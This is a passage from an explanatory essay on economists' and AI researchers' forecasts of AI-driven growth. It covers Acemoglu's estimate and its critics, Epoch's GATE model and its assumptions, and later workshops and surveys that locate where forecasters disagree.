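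Others have applied the formula to other kinds of evidence. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) combines it with an adoption timeline based on earlier technologies. The group's very preliminary calculation is that AI could reduce US federal deficits by \$400 billion between 2026 and 2035. Anthropic estimates how long the tasks in people's conversations with its chatbot, Claude, would have taken without it, and uses Hulten's theorem to turn the time saved into a figure for the whole economy.

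Such conversations cover far more kinds of work than three experiments can. But people bring a chatbot the tasks they expect it to be good at, and the conversations don't show how long they spend checking the answers. Saving time on one task may also do little to speed up the whole job. *AI Economics* (2026) points out that a lawyer who drafts twice as fast still has to wait for client meetings, reviews and court dates.

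### What Acemoglu left out

Most of these estimates keep Acemoglu's framework but change its inputs. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued that the framework's omissions are a bigger problem. Acemoglu's total leaves out two of the four ways AI can raise productivity: improving machines that already do a task, and creating new tasks. It also leaves out faster science. Tabarrok thought these were the most important effects, and that a paper that excludes them should not claim to cover the macroeconomics of AI.

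He was particularly critical of the first omission. He argued that much of the growth in the second industrial revolution came from improving work that machines already did, with electric power, better machine tools and cheaper steel. The technology behind chatbots is already helping to train robots, drive cars and detect credit card fraud. Even small gains of this kind could exceed Acemoglu's total estimate. By Hulten's theorem, if AI improved machines by 10% in tasks worth 10% of GDP, TFP would rise by 1%.

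Acemoglu leaves this out on the grounds that generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over. He cites a finding by Eloundou and colleagues that the occupations most exposed to AI tend to be less exposed to robots. That finding is about which workers AI will affect and doesn't show whether AI will make robots better, so Tabarrok's objection stands.

Acemoglu gives a fuller defense of leaving out new tasks. He says their effects are hard to measure, the industry is more interested in automation and in making money from personal data, and better uses may require new institutions and regulation. He thinks much larger gains are possible. For example, AI could give electricians, nurses and teachers reliable information while they work on a problem. But he does not expect such gains without a fundamental change in what the industry builds. His low estimate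 is therefore partly a forecast about AI companies' choices, and someone could accept all four of his inputs and still reject that forecast.

He also warns that some new tasks will be harmful. In a study of college students, the average user would pay \$53 a month to keep using Instagram or TikTok, but \$19 a month to have everyone they knew, themselves included, stop using it. Acemoglu applies that ratio to social media, digital advertising and cyberattacks, and calculates that AI could add 2% to GDP through these areas while making people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72%. Tabarrok replied that there is no evidence that AI's new products will resemble social media, or that the bad ones will outnumber the good. Acemoglu calls the calculation very speculative, and it does not affect his 0.66% estimate.

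Tabarrok's last objection was that the ratings and experiments used AI systems from 2023 or earlier, while the forecast runs to about 2034. He doubted that a list of exposed jobs drawn up in 2018 would have included graphic design or creative writing, which were near the top of such lists a few years later. Eloundou and colleagues did allow for new software built on language models, so the 20% covers more than what ChatGPT could do in 2023. But the savings of 27% and 7% don't allow for any improvement in AI.

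Acemoglu has publicly stood by his estimate. In an August essay for Fortune (2024), he repeated that AI would meaningfully affect only 4.6% of tasks within a decade, the product of his first two inputs. He wrote that AI could help doctors with diagnosis, but that this would require much more reliable models. In MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, he questioned the optimists' argument about new tasks, asking, "Where will the new tasks for humans with generative AI come from?" The published version of his paper does not cite Aghion and Bunel, and its headline figure is lower than the draft's.

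### The MIT calculator

The MIT Stone Center on Inequality and Shaping the Future of Work, which Acemoglu co-directs, has since compared the rival estimates in an online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. It opens with Acemoglu's inputs next to Aghion and Bunel's and shows the ratio between them. Users can choose either set or enter their own values, change the number of years, and submit new studies. The calculator doesn't indicate which inputs are right, but it shows that the tenfold gap comes from the inputs and not from rival theories.

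By November 2026 the comparison had a third column, for a model by Anton Korinek, Chad Jones and three co-authors. Korinek now leads the study of transformative AI's economic effects at Anthropic, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026). The column has three scenarios, all of which run for six years, to 2030:

| Input | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
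|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of occasions on which people use AI for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving on each occasion | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Labor's share of income | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| TFP gain over six years | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| TFP gain per year | 0.12 points | 0.51 points | 2.10 points |

The definitions differ from those in the other columns. The second input measures how often people actually use AI, not how often using it would be profitable. The model also expresses savings as logarithms, which the table converts to percentages. The model's largest saving, 0.8 on the log scale, is a 55% cost reduction. Entering it as 80% in Acemoglu's formula would give far too large a result, though the difference hardly matters for small savings.

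In the modest scenario, TFP rises about as much in six years as Acemoglu expects in ten. In the substantial scenario, it grows somewhat more slowly than Aghion and Bunel expect, and in the extreme scenario, three times as fast. The extreme scenario has AI affecting somewhat fewer tasks than they assume, but people use it more often, it saves more each time, and the gains arrive in six years instead of ten. Wider exposure, more frequent use and larger savings contribute about equally to the difference from Acemoglu's estimate. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, the paper behind the column, puts GDP 32% higher by 2030 in the extreme scenario, or a little under five extra percentage points of growth a year. That would be extraordinary for the United States, but still far below a threshold of 15%.

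### Why the formula stops short of explosive growth

No choice of inputs would make the formula forecast explosive growth. If AI could do every task, were always profitable to use, and eliminated labor costs entirely, the first three inputs would all be 100%. With Acemoglu's labor share, the TFP gain would then be 53.5%, or 4.4% a year over ten years. Cutting costs by 53.5% would more than double productivity, but the formula understates the gain because it relies on Hulten's theorem, which holds only for small changes.

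Even a correct figure would describe a one-time gain, after which growth would return to its old rate. The formula compares an economy that has adopted a given set of AI abilities with one that has not. None of the four inputs represents the feedback loop in the takeoff modelers' work, in which output pays for more AI workers.

Acemoglu's underlying model contains part of the feedback behind explosive growth, since its machines are made from the economy's own output. He adds a condition to keep output finite, noting that otherwise output would produce machines, which would produce more output, without limit. In a footnote, he cites Davidson's report as an example of an explosive growth forecast. He concludes that a "singularity" cannot be completely ruled out, but that there is no evidence of one so far and that his paper does not address it.

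The larger omission in both Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's is AI's effect on research. Trammell and Korinek cite a ratio at which technology grows one third as fast as research effort. At that ratio, AI would match the yearly gain in Acemoglu's estimate if it raised the annual growth rate of effective research effort by just 0.2 percentage points, and the gain in Aghion and Bunel's if it raised that rate by about two points. The full effect would take longer than a decade to arrive, so these numbers do not refute a ten-year forecast, but they show how much could depend on AI's effect on research.

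In 2017, Aghion helped work out the conditions under which automated research makes growth explode. In their 2024 note, he and Bunel say that automating research could raise the growth rate permanently, whereas automating the production of goods raises it only for a time. They compare AI to calculus, which transformed physics, and to the polished lenses that revealed microorganisms. But they deliberately leave AI's effect on research out of their estimate, because its size and timing are so uncertain. AI has proposed millions of possible new materials, for example, but someone still has to make and test them.

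AI Frontiers compares Acemoglu's 0.71% with scenarios by Korinek in which GDP grows by as much as 18% a year, and lists the automation of innovation as one of three questions that divide such forecasts. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Acemoglu estimates a ten-year total for AI that cuts costs in some existing tasks, while Korinek's highest-growth scenarios assume AI that can do nearly all existing tasks.

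The two kinds of forecast conflict only if such AI arrives within the ten years Acemoglu's forecast covers. He addresses that possibility briefly, writing that AI might revolutionize science but is unlikely to do so on a large scale within a decade. A takeoff modeler who expects AI to automate research by the early 2030s could accept Hulten's theorem and every experiment Acemoglu cites, and would disagree with him mainly about that prediction.

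## 2025: Epoch's GATE model, built for both groups

In March 2025 Epoch AI released the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or GATE, which is built around the feedback loop missing from Acemoglu's formula. *GATE*, the paper describing the model (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), aims to show economists how computing power and better algorithms make AI more capable, and to give AI researchers the economics that purely technical forecasts leave out, such as the cost of expanding an industry quickly.

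The model borrows from both groups. Its research equations come from Chad Jones's 1995 growth model, and its link between computing power and automation comes from work by Cotra and Davidson. Andrei Potlogea, one of its main developers, teaches economics at the University of Edinburgh. Epoch AI's announcement, *GATE* (2025), thanks the economist Ben Golub and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt for extensive reviews, and Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Tyler Cowen for feedback.

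### Investment buys computing power

The central quantity in GATE is effective compute, written $C$. It is the number of operations the world's AI chips can do in a year, $Q$, multiplied by a measure of how good the algorithms are, $S$:

$$C=Q\,S$$

If a new algorithm halves the operations needed for a given result, $S$ doubles, and every existing chip becomes twice as useful. Better chip designs improve only the chips people buy afterwards.

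Research improves both chips and algorithms. If $H$ is the number of operations a year that a dollar of hardware buys, and $R$ is spending on chip research, then $H$ grows at the rate

$$g_H=\theta\,H^{-\beta}R^{\lambda}$$

Here $\theta$ is a constant that matches the equation to current progress, and $\beta$ (ideas getting harder to find) and $\lambda$ (crowding) are as before. Algorithms follow an equation of the same form. Epoch puts the return to research effort, $\lambda/\beta$, at 5.2 for chips and 1.25 for algorithms, against 0.32 for the US economy as a whole. But $R$ is in dollars, and Epoch assumes that 1% more spending buys only about 0.35% more research effort. That lowers $\lambda$ to 0.14, so a thousandfold increase in spending makes progress only 2.6 times as fast. Progress also slows as efficiency nears a ceiling, which Epoch sets at 100,000 times today's level for chips and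 10,000 times for algorithms.

Buying chips quickly is expensive. Suppose the world adds a fraction $x$ of its existing computing power in one year. With Epoch's default values, the average cost of the new chips is their normal price multiplied by

$$\frac{(1+2x)^4-1}{8x}$$

Adding a tenth of the existing stock costs about 1.3 times the normal price, adding half costs 3.75 times, and adding as much as already exists costs ten times. The 2 in the formula represents an adjustment time of two years, roughly how long it takes to build a chip factory. Epoch chose an exponent of 4 because it judged chip supply to be much harder to expand than ordinary industry, for which it uses an exponent of 2.

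### Computing power automates tasks

Some effective compute goes into training AI systems and the rest into running them. More training lets AI do more kinds of task. Running a system for longer can partly replace training: up to 100,000 times as much computation per task counts as about 300 times as much training. With $C_T$ for training compute after that adjustment, the share of tasks that AI can do is roughly

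$$a=0.1+0.9\times\frac{\log_{10}C_T-30.5}{6}$$

The share of tasks automated stays at 10% until $C_T$ reaches $10^{30.5}$ operations, then rises by 15 percentage points with each tenfold increase, reaching 100% at $10^{36.5}$. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about $5\times10^{25}$ operations, so full automation needs about 60 billion times as much, minus any training compute that longer running time can replace.

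The number of "digital workers" available for each task depends on how much computing power AI needs to do it. Epoch assumes that matching one human worker for a year takes $10^{15}$ operations on the easiest task and $10^{24}$ on the hardest. The computing power available for running AI at the start of 2025 would support ten trillion digital workers on the easiest task but only 10,000 on the hardest.

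### Automated tasks raise output, and output pays for more compute

Digital and human workers then produce output together with ordinary capital $K$:

$$Y=A\,N^{0.65}K^{0.35},\qquad N=\left(\int_0^1 X_i^{\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho}$$

$N$ is effective labor, which combines the work $X_i$ done on each task $i$. People and digital workers share the automated tasks, and only people can do the others. The substitution parameter $\rho$ is another way of writing the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Epoch's default is $-0.65$, which gives

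$$\sigma=\frac{1}{1-\rho}=\frac{1}{1.65}\approx0.61$$

(Labor's exponent is also 0.65, by coincidence.) Users can set $\rho$ from $-0.2$ to $-5$, which gives elasticities from 0.83 to 0.17. That range includes the elasticity of 0.2 implied by Jones's 19% calculation.

The default comes from the range of estimates that Erdil and Besiroglu cited in 2023, 0.45 to 0.87. It has the same weakness, because those estimates are for capital and labor, not for tasks.

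Finally, GATE has a "social planner" decide how much to invest. This imaginary decision-maker wants people to consume as much as possible over time, with less weight on the distant future. Each year the planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and the two kinds of research. More output allows more investment in AI, which raises output further. There is no exact solution, so a computer searches for the best plan. A year after the release, Epoch AI described the search method as "clunky" and the model, which has more than forty parameters, as sometimes unstable. By then Epoch was testing AI systems by having them rebuild GATE.

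### Fast growth at 30% automation

Three months after the release, Potlogea and Ho reported that, with the model's default values, growth in gross world product may exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires AI to be able to do roughly 50 to 70% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho had expected explosive growth eventually, but not so long before full automation.

These results may seem to contradict Aghion and colleagues, who found that with an elasticity below 1 growth explodes only if machines can do everything. But that is a statement about the long run. Growth can be very fast for as long as automation itself is fast, and a rough calculation shows how. Epoch takes the current trend to be a tenfold increase in training compute every two years. At 15% of tasks for each tenfold increase, AI takes over another 7.5% of all tasks every year. Suppose there are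 plenty of digital workers for the automated tasks, and people move to the tasks that remain. If a share $a$ is already automated, output over the next year is multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1-a}{1-a-0.075}\right)^{0.65\left(1-\frac{1}{\rho}\right)}$$

If displaced workers never find other tasks, the exponent shrinks to $-0.65/\rho$. The resulting growth rates are:

| Share of tasks already automated | $\rho=-0.65$ ($\sigma=0.61$) | $\rho=-2$ ($\sigma=0.33$) | $\rho=-5$ ($\sigma=0.17$) | $\rho=-0.65$, nobody changes task | $\rho=-5$, nobody changes task |
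|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21% | 12% | 9% | 12% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 31% | 17% | 14% | 18% | 2% |
| 70% | 61% | 32% | 25% | 33% | 4% |

This is much cruder than GATE. It ignores growth in ordinary capital, which would raise the figures, and the cost of running AI, which would lower them. Still, the first column comes close to Potlogea and Ho's results. Lowering $\rho$ mostly delays the boom. Growth reaches 30% when about half of tasks are automated if $\rho$ is $-0.65$, and when about three quarters are if it is $-5$. Potlogea and Ho likewise found that much stronger bottlenecks usually did not prevent a large acceleration.

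In the last column, where tasks are very poor substitutes and people cannot move between them, growth instead stays within the ordinary range until most tasks are automated. Even raising automation from 90% to 97.5% of tasks would bring growth of only about 20%.

Potlogea and Ho tested a version in which nobody changes task, along with two other features that slow growth. The first was an "R&D wedge", which makes research less productive because companies capture only part of its benefits. The second was uncertainty, with investors seeing a 50% chance that AI would never get past 30% of tasks. In that run, growth was 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it still became explosive around full automation. But they list no change to $\rho$, so the run apparently kept the default of $-0.65$. They don't report testing the combination in the last column, which is the most favorable to the skeptics.

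The uncertainty setting is also more limited than its name suggests. Investors may fear that AI will stall, but in the simulation it never does. Epoch AI explains in the model's documentation that the true limit on automation is always the most optimistic one investors consider possible. Users can impose a lower limit, such as 80% of tasks, and Epoch says the path up to that point usually looks much the same. With $\rho$ at $-0.65$, going from 10% to 80% automation could multiply effective labor by up to 45, which is enough for a long boom but not for endless acceleration.

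### The $25 trillion puzzle

GATE's planner would have invested about \$25 trillion in AI in 2025, nearly a quarter of world output. By comparison, OpenAI and its partners committed \$500 billion to their Stargate data center project. The planner spends so much because the world's workers earn about \$50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI produce much of that value. Achieving automation even a few years sooner therefore justifies enormous spending.

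Potlogea and Ho tried to explain why real investors spend so much less. The R&D wedge barely changed the figure. Adding uncertainty reduced it from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above actual spending. They suggest that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes, may not know how much physical work will cost to automate, or may be reluctant to believe in such a large change. They also accept that investors may see something the model leaves out.

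They nevertheless treat the gap as some evidence that the world is investing too little. The gap is at least as good a reason to doubt the model, which got the first year's investment wrong by a factor of at least fifty. They are more willing to reject its growth forecasts. By default, GATE predicts growth of 23% in 2027, which they call "far too aggressive to be plausible". Epoch asks users to read the results as a description of how the model's parts interact, not as Epoch's forecast.

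### An invented line from compute to automation

According to Epoch's documentation, GATE's results depend most on how much compute full automation requires, how early automation starts on the way there, and how much progress research on chips and algorithms produces. There is very little evidence on the first two. The estimate of $10^{36.5}$ operations for full automation comes from Cotra's comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, and Epoch considers anything from $10^{33}$ to $10^{41}$ plausible. The straight line leading up to full automation follows Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff.

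Philip Trammell singled out this part of GATE when he talked to Anson Ho on Epoch After Hours. He doubted that anyone could name an amount of compute that would certainly be enough to automate everything, and he thought the line between that point and the present was made up. Ho agreed that it was "pretty made up" and asked what Epoch should do instead. Trammell suggested waiting for a record of tasks that AI has fully automated and extending the trend from there. He praised METR for doing something similar with the length of tasks that AI can complete.

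The slope of that line has a large effect on growth. If each tenfold increase in compute automated 5% of tasks instead of 15%, the 21% in the first row of the table would fall to 6%. That is a larger change than the table shows for lowering $\rho$ to $-5$. Growth economists and takeoff modelers have argued far more about elasticities than about this slope.

Trammell also questioned whether work divides neatly into tasks. He took his example from Pamela Mishkin, a researcher at OpenAI, who once had to explain a point to him in an email and then discuss it on a call. An AI could have written the email faster, but Mishkin would then have had to study its wording before the call, so it was quicker to write the email herself. In such cases, automating one task gains nothing until AI can also do the next. Growth would come later and more suddenly than a task-based model predicts. It might also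 end up larger, because one AI system could remember and connect far more work than any person can.

### What GATE leaves out

GATE users cannot add barriers to adoption such as licensing boards, unions or slow procurement. The model's planner puts AI to work as soon as it pays, whereas the OECD economists expected firms to take years to adopt even the AI that already existed. Digital workers in the model can also do physical tasks without robots. The *GATE* paper lists these and training data shortages among the model's omissions, and suggests that a later version include rules protecting jobs such as lawyer or judge.

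Potlogea and Ho reply that anyone who keeps adding bottlenecks until the results look reasonable stops learning from the model. That warning is fair, but it applies equally to leaving out bottlenecks that everyone expects. They also say that criticism comes from both sides, since some AI researchers find GATE too cautious. This supports their advice against extreme confidence, but it doesn't show that the errors cancel out.

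The AI researchers have a point that GATE is cautious. It holds total factor productivity constant, so AI never speeds up science outside chips and algorithms. The model therefore omits the increasing-returns argument that Besiroglu had found most persuasive in 2023. Including it would often make consumption infinite at a finite date, making the planner's problem very hard to solve. GATE also rules out a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves its own algorithms without much new hardware or economic growth. Fast growth in GATE comes from building more digital workers, so doubts about the return to research in general, such as those of the Foundation for American Innovation, count less against the model.

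Another omission favors the optimists. GATE has many tasks but only one product, which people can consume without limit, so the model cannot show the shift in spending toward slowly improving services that Vollrath described. Potlogea and Ho say that Baumol effects were weaker than they expected, but they tested only bottlenecks in production, not in consumer demand.

Trammell thinks such effects could continue even after full automation. New products start as a tiny share of spending. Their share grows as they get cheaper, then shrinks once people have enough of them. Products in the middle of this cycle dominate GDP, and by definition they are not yet very cheap. Measured growth could therefore stay modest for a while even as life changed enormously, though Trammell would be surprised if it stayed near today's rate indefinitely.

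### One model behind the whole debate

More broadly, Trammell complained that people on both sides reason from the same model, Chad Jones's, and neglect rival models in which automating research may not speed up growth because inventors need time to profit before someone overtakes them. He saw signs of this among AI companies, which spend heavily on each new system and then lose customers to a competitor's better one. In some of the rival models, research uses only equipment, so automating it would change nothing. Trammell considers that too extreme, and he still thinks Jones's model is closer to the truth if one has to choose.

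He also objected that Jones's equation lets progress become arbitrarily fast if enough researchers join at once, whereas no number of engineers can improve an assembly line by more than a certain amount in five minutes. This matters less in GATE than it might, because the low value of $\lambda$ already makes huge increases in research spending rather ineffective. The equation could also underestimate progress. Large teams work slowly partly because people share their thoughts through talk and writing. An AI system several times the size of a human mind would not have to split the work among several people, so it might relieve a bottleneck that has always slowed research.

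Trammell described economic theory as "primarily a destructive project", more useful for showing that an intuition can fail than for working out what will happen. On that view, economists can use GATE to refute the claim that weak links *must* prevent explosive growth, but not to show that they won't prevent it. Trammell did not conclude that explosive growth is unlikely.

### Epoch's position after GATE

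Potlogea and Ho came to believe that explosive growth could occur in a wider range of cases than they had thought. They now find confident skepticism, which they say dominates among economists, "very difficult to rationalize". But they recommend a "third way" between the skeptics and those who are certain of explosive growth. They reject extreme views, such as a chance below 1% or above 99% that growth above 30% a year is possible by the end of the century. Many skeptics could also reject those extremes without changing their minds. In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu had gone further, calling any chance below 20% unreasonably low if AI could do most or all tasks. Potlogea and Ho give no new probability of their own.

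Even within Epoch, researchers still disagreed about timing after GATE. In a 2025 podcast, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had both worked on the model, debated when economic growth would exceed 5% a year for several years in a row. Erdil's median estimate was about 35 years away, and Barnett's was 10 to 15.

They disagreed mainly about how soon AI could plan and act on its own. Erdil pointed out that language models of the time could recall obscure theorems but failed at simple puzzles. In one, a model had to find a password in one of 16 numbered files, knowing that if any file was empty, all the lower-numbered ones were empty too. The password therefore had to be in the last file, but the models opened files at random. Barnett expected more computing power and more training by trial and error to fix such failures within years, as they had in games, language and mathematics. Erdil replied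 that those successes had taken a billionfold increase in computing power over a decade, which developers could not repeat, and that solving one problem tended to reveal another.

Erdil had already come closer to Barnett's view. His estimate for AI that could do any remote job had moved from about 2064 to about 2055, partly because AI had improved at mathematics and earned revenue faster than he expected. Even Barnett, the more optimistic of the two, did not expect 5% growth until the late 2030s, whereas GATE's default settings predict 23% growth a decade earlier.

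## 2024 to early 2026: workshops and a survey on where the disagreement lies

Economists began holding meetings about AI as capable as the AI in GATE a year before Epoch released that model. In March 2024, a workshop on the economics of transformative AI met at Asilomar, California. Later that year, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, set out a research agenda based on the workshop's discussions. Erik Brynjolfsson directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which paid for the work, and Ajay Agrawal is an economist at the University of Toronto. Philip Trammell helped with the research.

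The agenda has 16 questions in nine areas, ranging from growth and inequality to geopolitics and how people will find meaning if machines do the work. Four of the questions are about growth: how AI will change its rate and causes, which bottlenecks will matter most, which inputs will become scarce, and what human skills will be worth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't answer them or give a probability of explosive growth. But they list output growth of at least 30% a year, a threshold from Davidson's summary of his report, as one possible sign that transformative AI has arrived. Growth economists outside this group had reviewed that threshold skeptically three years earlier.

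They also list things to measure, including the elasticity of substitution between AI and human labor, the energy AI uses, and long-term interest rates, which might rise if investors expected much faster growth. They are wary of another popular measure, the percentage of human tasks that AI can do. Machines have probably taken over more than 80% of the tasks people did in 1800, and people found other things to do. This is a problem for GATE, which uses a fixed list of tasks and predicts very fast growth once AI can do 30% of them.

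In October 2024, 30 economists, AI policy experts and forecasters met in Boston for two days to consider how AI might affect the economy by 2030. *Conference Report Threshold 2030* lists OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, MIT and the OECD among their organizations. In 2025, the Windfall Trust, a nonprofit, and the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) each held a workshop.

Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal organized the NBER meeting, held at Stanford in September. According to NBER's *Economics of Transformative AI Workshop, Fall 2025* (2025), each paper had 20 minutes for presentation, ten for a discussant and 20 for audience questions. The organizers had asked authors to suspend disbelief and assume AI resembling a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. One paper was about AI in research and development, an effect that neither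 Acemoglu nor Aghion and Bunel had included in their estimates. The resulting book, NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, collects sixteen studies on topics including innovation, market structure, employment and human purpose.

Asking economists to assume very capable AI got them to work on the takeoff modelers' scenario, but it could not show how likely they thought that scenario was or whether they would forecast explosive growth if it happened.

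### Besiroglu's seminar at Stanford

Tamay Besiroglu, who by then ran the startup Mechanize, gave a seminar on the disagreement at Brynjolfsson's Stanford Digital Economy Lab on October 27, 2025. In the abstract, *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future* (2025), he contrasts economists who expect growth of about 2% more or less indefinitely with top AI researchers who expect Dyson spheres soon (imagined structures that capture most of a star's energy). He promised to explain why economists are skeptical and what evidence might change their minds.

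Students wrote the fullest account of the talk, Alma Mater's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*. It describes the talk as a conversation with Brynjolfsson, whom Stanford's page does not mention. In this account, Besiroglu cited a recent survey in which leading growth economists, including Angus Deaton, Chad Jones and Robert Gordon, expected about 2% growth over the coming century. Most gave a 90% range of 1% to 4%. Some details may be wrong, since the students name an AI forecaster "Cole Suman", who is probably Carl Shulman.

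Stanford's page confirms the 2% figure but not the survey. The closest match is a survey that the research institute Resources for the Future ran in 2019 and 2020 to help estimate the damage from carbon emissions. *The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021) lists ten participants, including Acemoglu, Brynjolfsson, Gordon and Jones but not Deaton, so Besiroglu may have meant a different survey. If he meant this one, it was not recent, and the economists answered it before ChatGPT existed.

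The long-run averages in the Resources for the Future survey also reveal little about explosive growth. The economists' combined answers give a 98% chance that growth in income per person will average between −0.6% and 4.4% a year up to 2300. If growth were 30% a year for one decade and 2% a year for the rest of that period, the average would be 2.9%, well inside the range. An economist could therefore expect such a decade and still give an ordinary forecast for the next three centuries. Over a single century, the same decade would raise the average to 4.5%, just above the range the students report.

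According to the students, Besiroglu repeated the argument he had made since 2023, that AI would turn labor into something that investment can increase. He added that a chip that performs about as many operations per second as a human brain costs around \$50,000. If software could use the chip as efficiently as a brain works, he calculated, the chip might earn back its price within a year, and the number of digital workers could double annually.

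That doubling requires the owners to spend everything the chips earn on more chips. Under Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 formula, the economy must save 46% of its output for growth to exceed 30% if each digital worker costs \$50,000. A saving rate of 20% was enough at the \$15,000 they assumed then.

He attributed the economists' skepticism largely to professional habits. They extrapolate from the steady growth since the Second World War, prefer simple models that fit existing data, and usually study what happens when a known technology gets cheaper, not when machines gain entirely new abilities. The students report two suggestions for what might change the economists' minds: breakthroughs in simulated office work that make complex tasks much cheaper, and a long period of growth below 2% despite major advances in AI. The second is puzzling because it would confirm what the skeptics already believe.

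### Cunningham's diagnosis

That autumn the economist Tom Cunningham gave a simpler explanation, quoted by Karger and colleagues: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thought that forecasters differ mainly over how fast AI will improve, and that differences over AI's current effects, the speed of adoption, or how well AI's services can replace human ones mattered less.

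Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, compiled fourteen forecasts published between March 2023 and September 2025. Some of the main ones, from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the European Central Bank (ECB), Goldman Sachs, Epoch and two teams that included Korinek, line up well with how much each assumes AI can do:

| Forecast | What it assumes about AI | Effect on annual growth |
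|---|---|---|
| IMF, for Europe | Acemoglu's formula with much the same inputs | Adds 0.2 points |
| ECB, for the euro area | Acemoglu's formula, with tasks rated by GPT-4 | Adds 0.3 points |
| Goldman Sachs | AI does tasks up to level 4 on a 7-point scale of difficulty, with no robots | Adds 1.5 points |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | Cognitive workers become 30% more productive and innovation speeds up | Adds 2.8 points |
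| Korinek and Suh | AI can do every task within 20 years | Raises growth to 18% |
| Epoch's GATE | AI can do most tasks within 20 years | Raises growth to 30% by 2035 |

(Cunningham lists the last two figures as additions to growth, but they are total growth rates.)

Korinek's work is the best evidence for the diagnosis. He co-wrote one forecast that adds 2.8 points and another in which growth reaches 18%. The forecasts differ because they are about different kinds of AI, not because he changed his mind about how economies work.

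But the compilation can't establish that beliefs about AI explain the whole disagreement, because each author chose what kind of AI to model. Someone who forecasts the effects of modest AI may also think that much more capable AI would change little, and none of the fourteen forecasts gives a skeptic's view of full automation. A model's result also doesn't always match its builder's opinion. Cunningham quotes Ege Erdil, who led the work on GATE, as saying that he doesn't personally expect 30% growth in the United States over the next ten years. The 2022 forecasting tournament is also evidence against Cunningham's conclusion, because superforecasters and AI experts disagreed much less about when AGI would arrive than about what it would do to growth.

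### A survey that holds AI constant

Asking everybody what growth would follow from a particular level of AI can separate the two kinds of disagreement. Karger and colleagues did this between October 2025 and February 2026. The fifteen authors include Trammell, several people from the Forecasting Research Institute, and the economist Basil Halperin, who had also helped with the Asilomar agenda. Open Philanthropy paid for the study.

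The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 from policy organizations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned \$100 an hour. Everyone read three descriptions of AI in 2030:

- **Slow progress:** AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
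- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere people can drive.
- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, beats every freelance programmer and paralegal, and can run robots that help in any home or factory.

In the scenarios, AI counted as having an ability only if it could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do. Karger and colleagues stressed that they described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or practical difficulties might delay its use.

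On average, economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. Superforecasters were slightly more cautious, with 45% on slow and 13% on rapid. Yet the forecasts of US growth stayed close to the recent rate of 2.4%, as the medians show:

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if rapid | Typical 80% range, 2045–49, if rapid |
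|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts (companies and policy) | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Karger and colleagues summarize the experts' forecast for growth under rapid progress as around 4%. Growth near that rate would resemble the boom of 1951 to 1973 and make the economy 25% larger by 2050 than the economists otherwise expect. It is still far below Davidson's 30%.

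The economists' 2.5% growth forecast is consistent with their view that substantial AI progress is likely. Their median forecasts for 2025–29 were 2.0% under slow progress, 2.6% under moderate and 3.3% under rapid, and weighting these by the average probabilities they gave each scenario yields 2.5%. Eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected for the same years were lower, between 1.9% and 2.1%.

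The economists' written reasons were mostly about the economy. They expected firms to adopt AI slowly and unevenly, as firms had with electricity and personal computers. They mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an aging population, trade wars and falling immigration. Some thought rapid progress could hurt growth if huge numbers of people left work or society became unstable. These reasons are more specific than the professional habits Besiroglu had described, though an economist can have both a habit of extrapolating and good reasons for it.

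### Splitting up the variance

Karger and colleagues then asked how much of the spread in economists' forecasts comes from disagreement about AI progress, and how much from disagreement about its effects. They fitted a probability distribution to each economist's answers and combined them. The variance of the combined distribution splits into four parts:

| Share of the variance in economists' forecasts | Growth, 2025–29 | Growth, 2045–49 | Labor force participation, 2050 |
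|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome in a given scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about AI progress | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about AI progress | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance comes from individual economists being very unsure what will happen, not from disagreement between them. Differences over the effects of AI account for about fifty times as much of their disagreement about near-term growth as differences over its progress. Karger and colleagues concluded that Cunningham was wrong.

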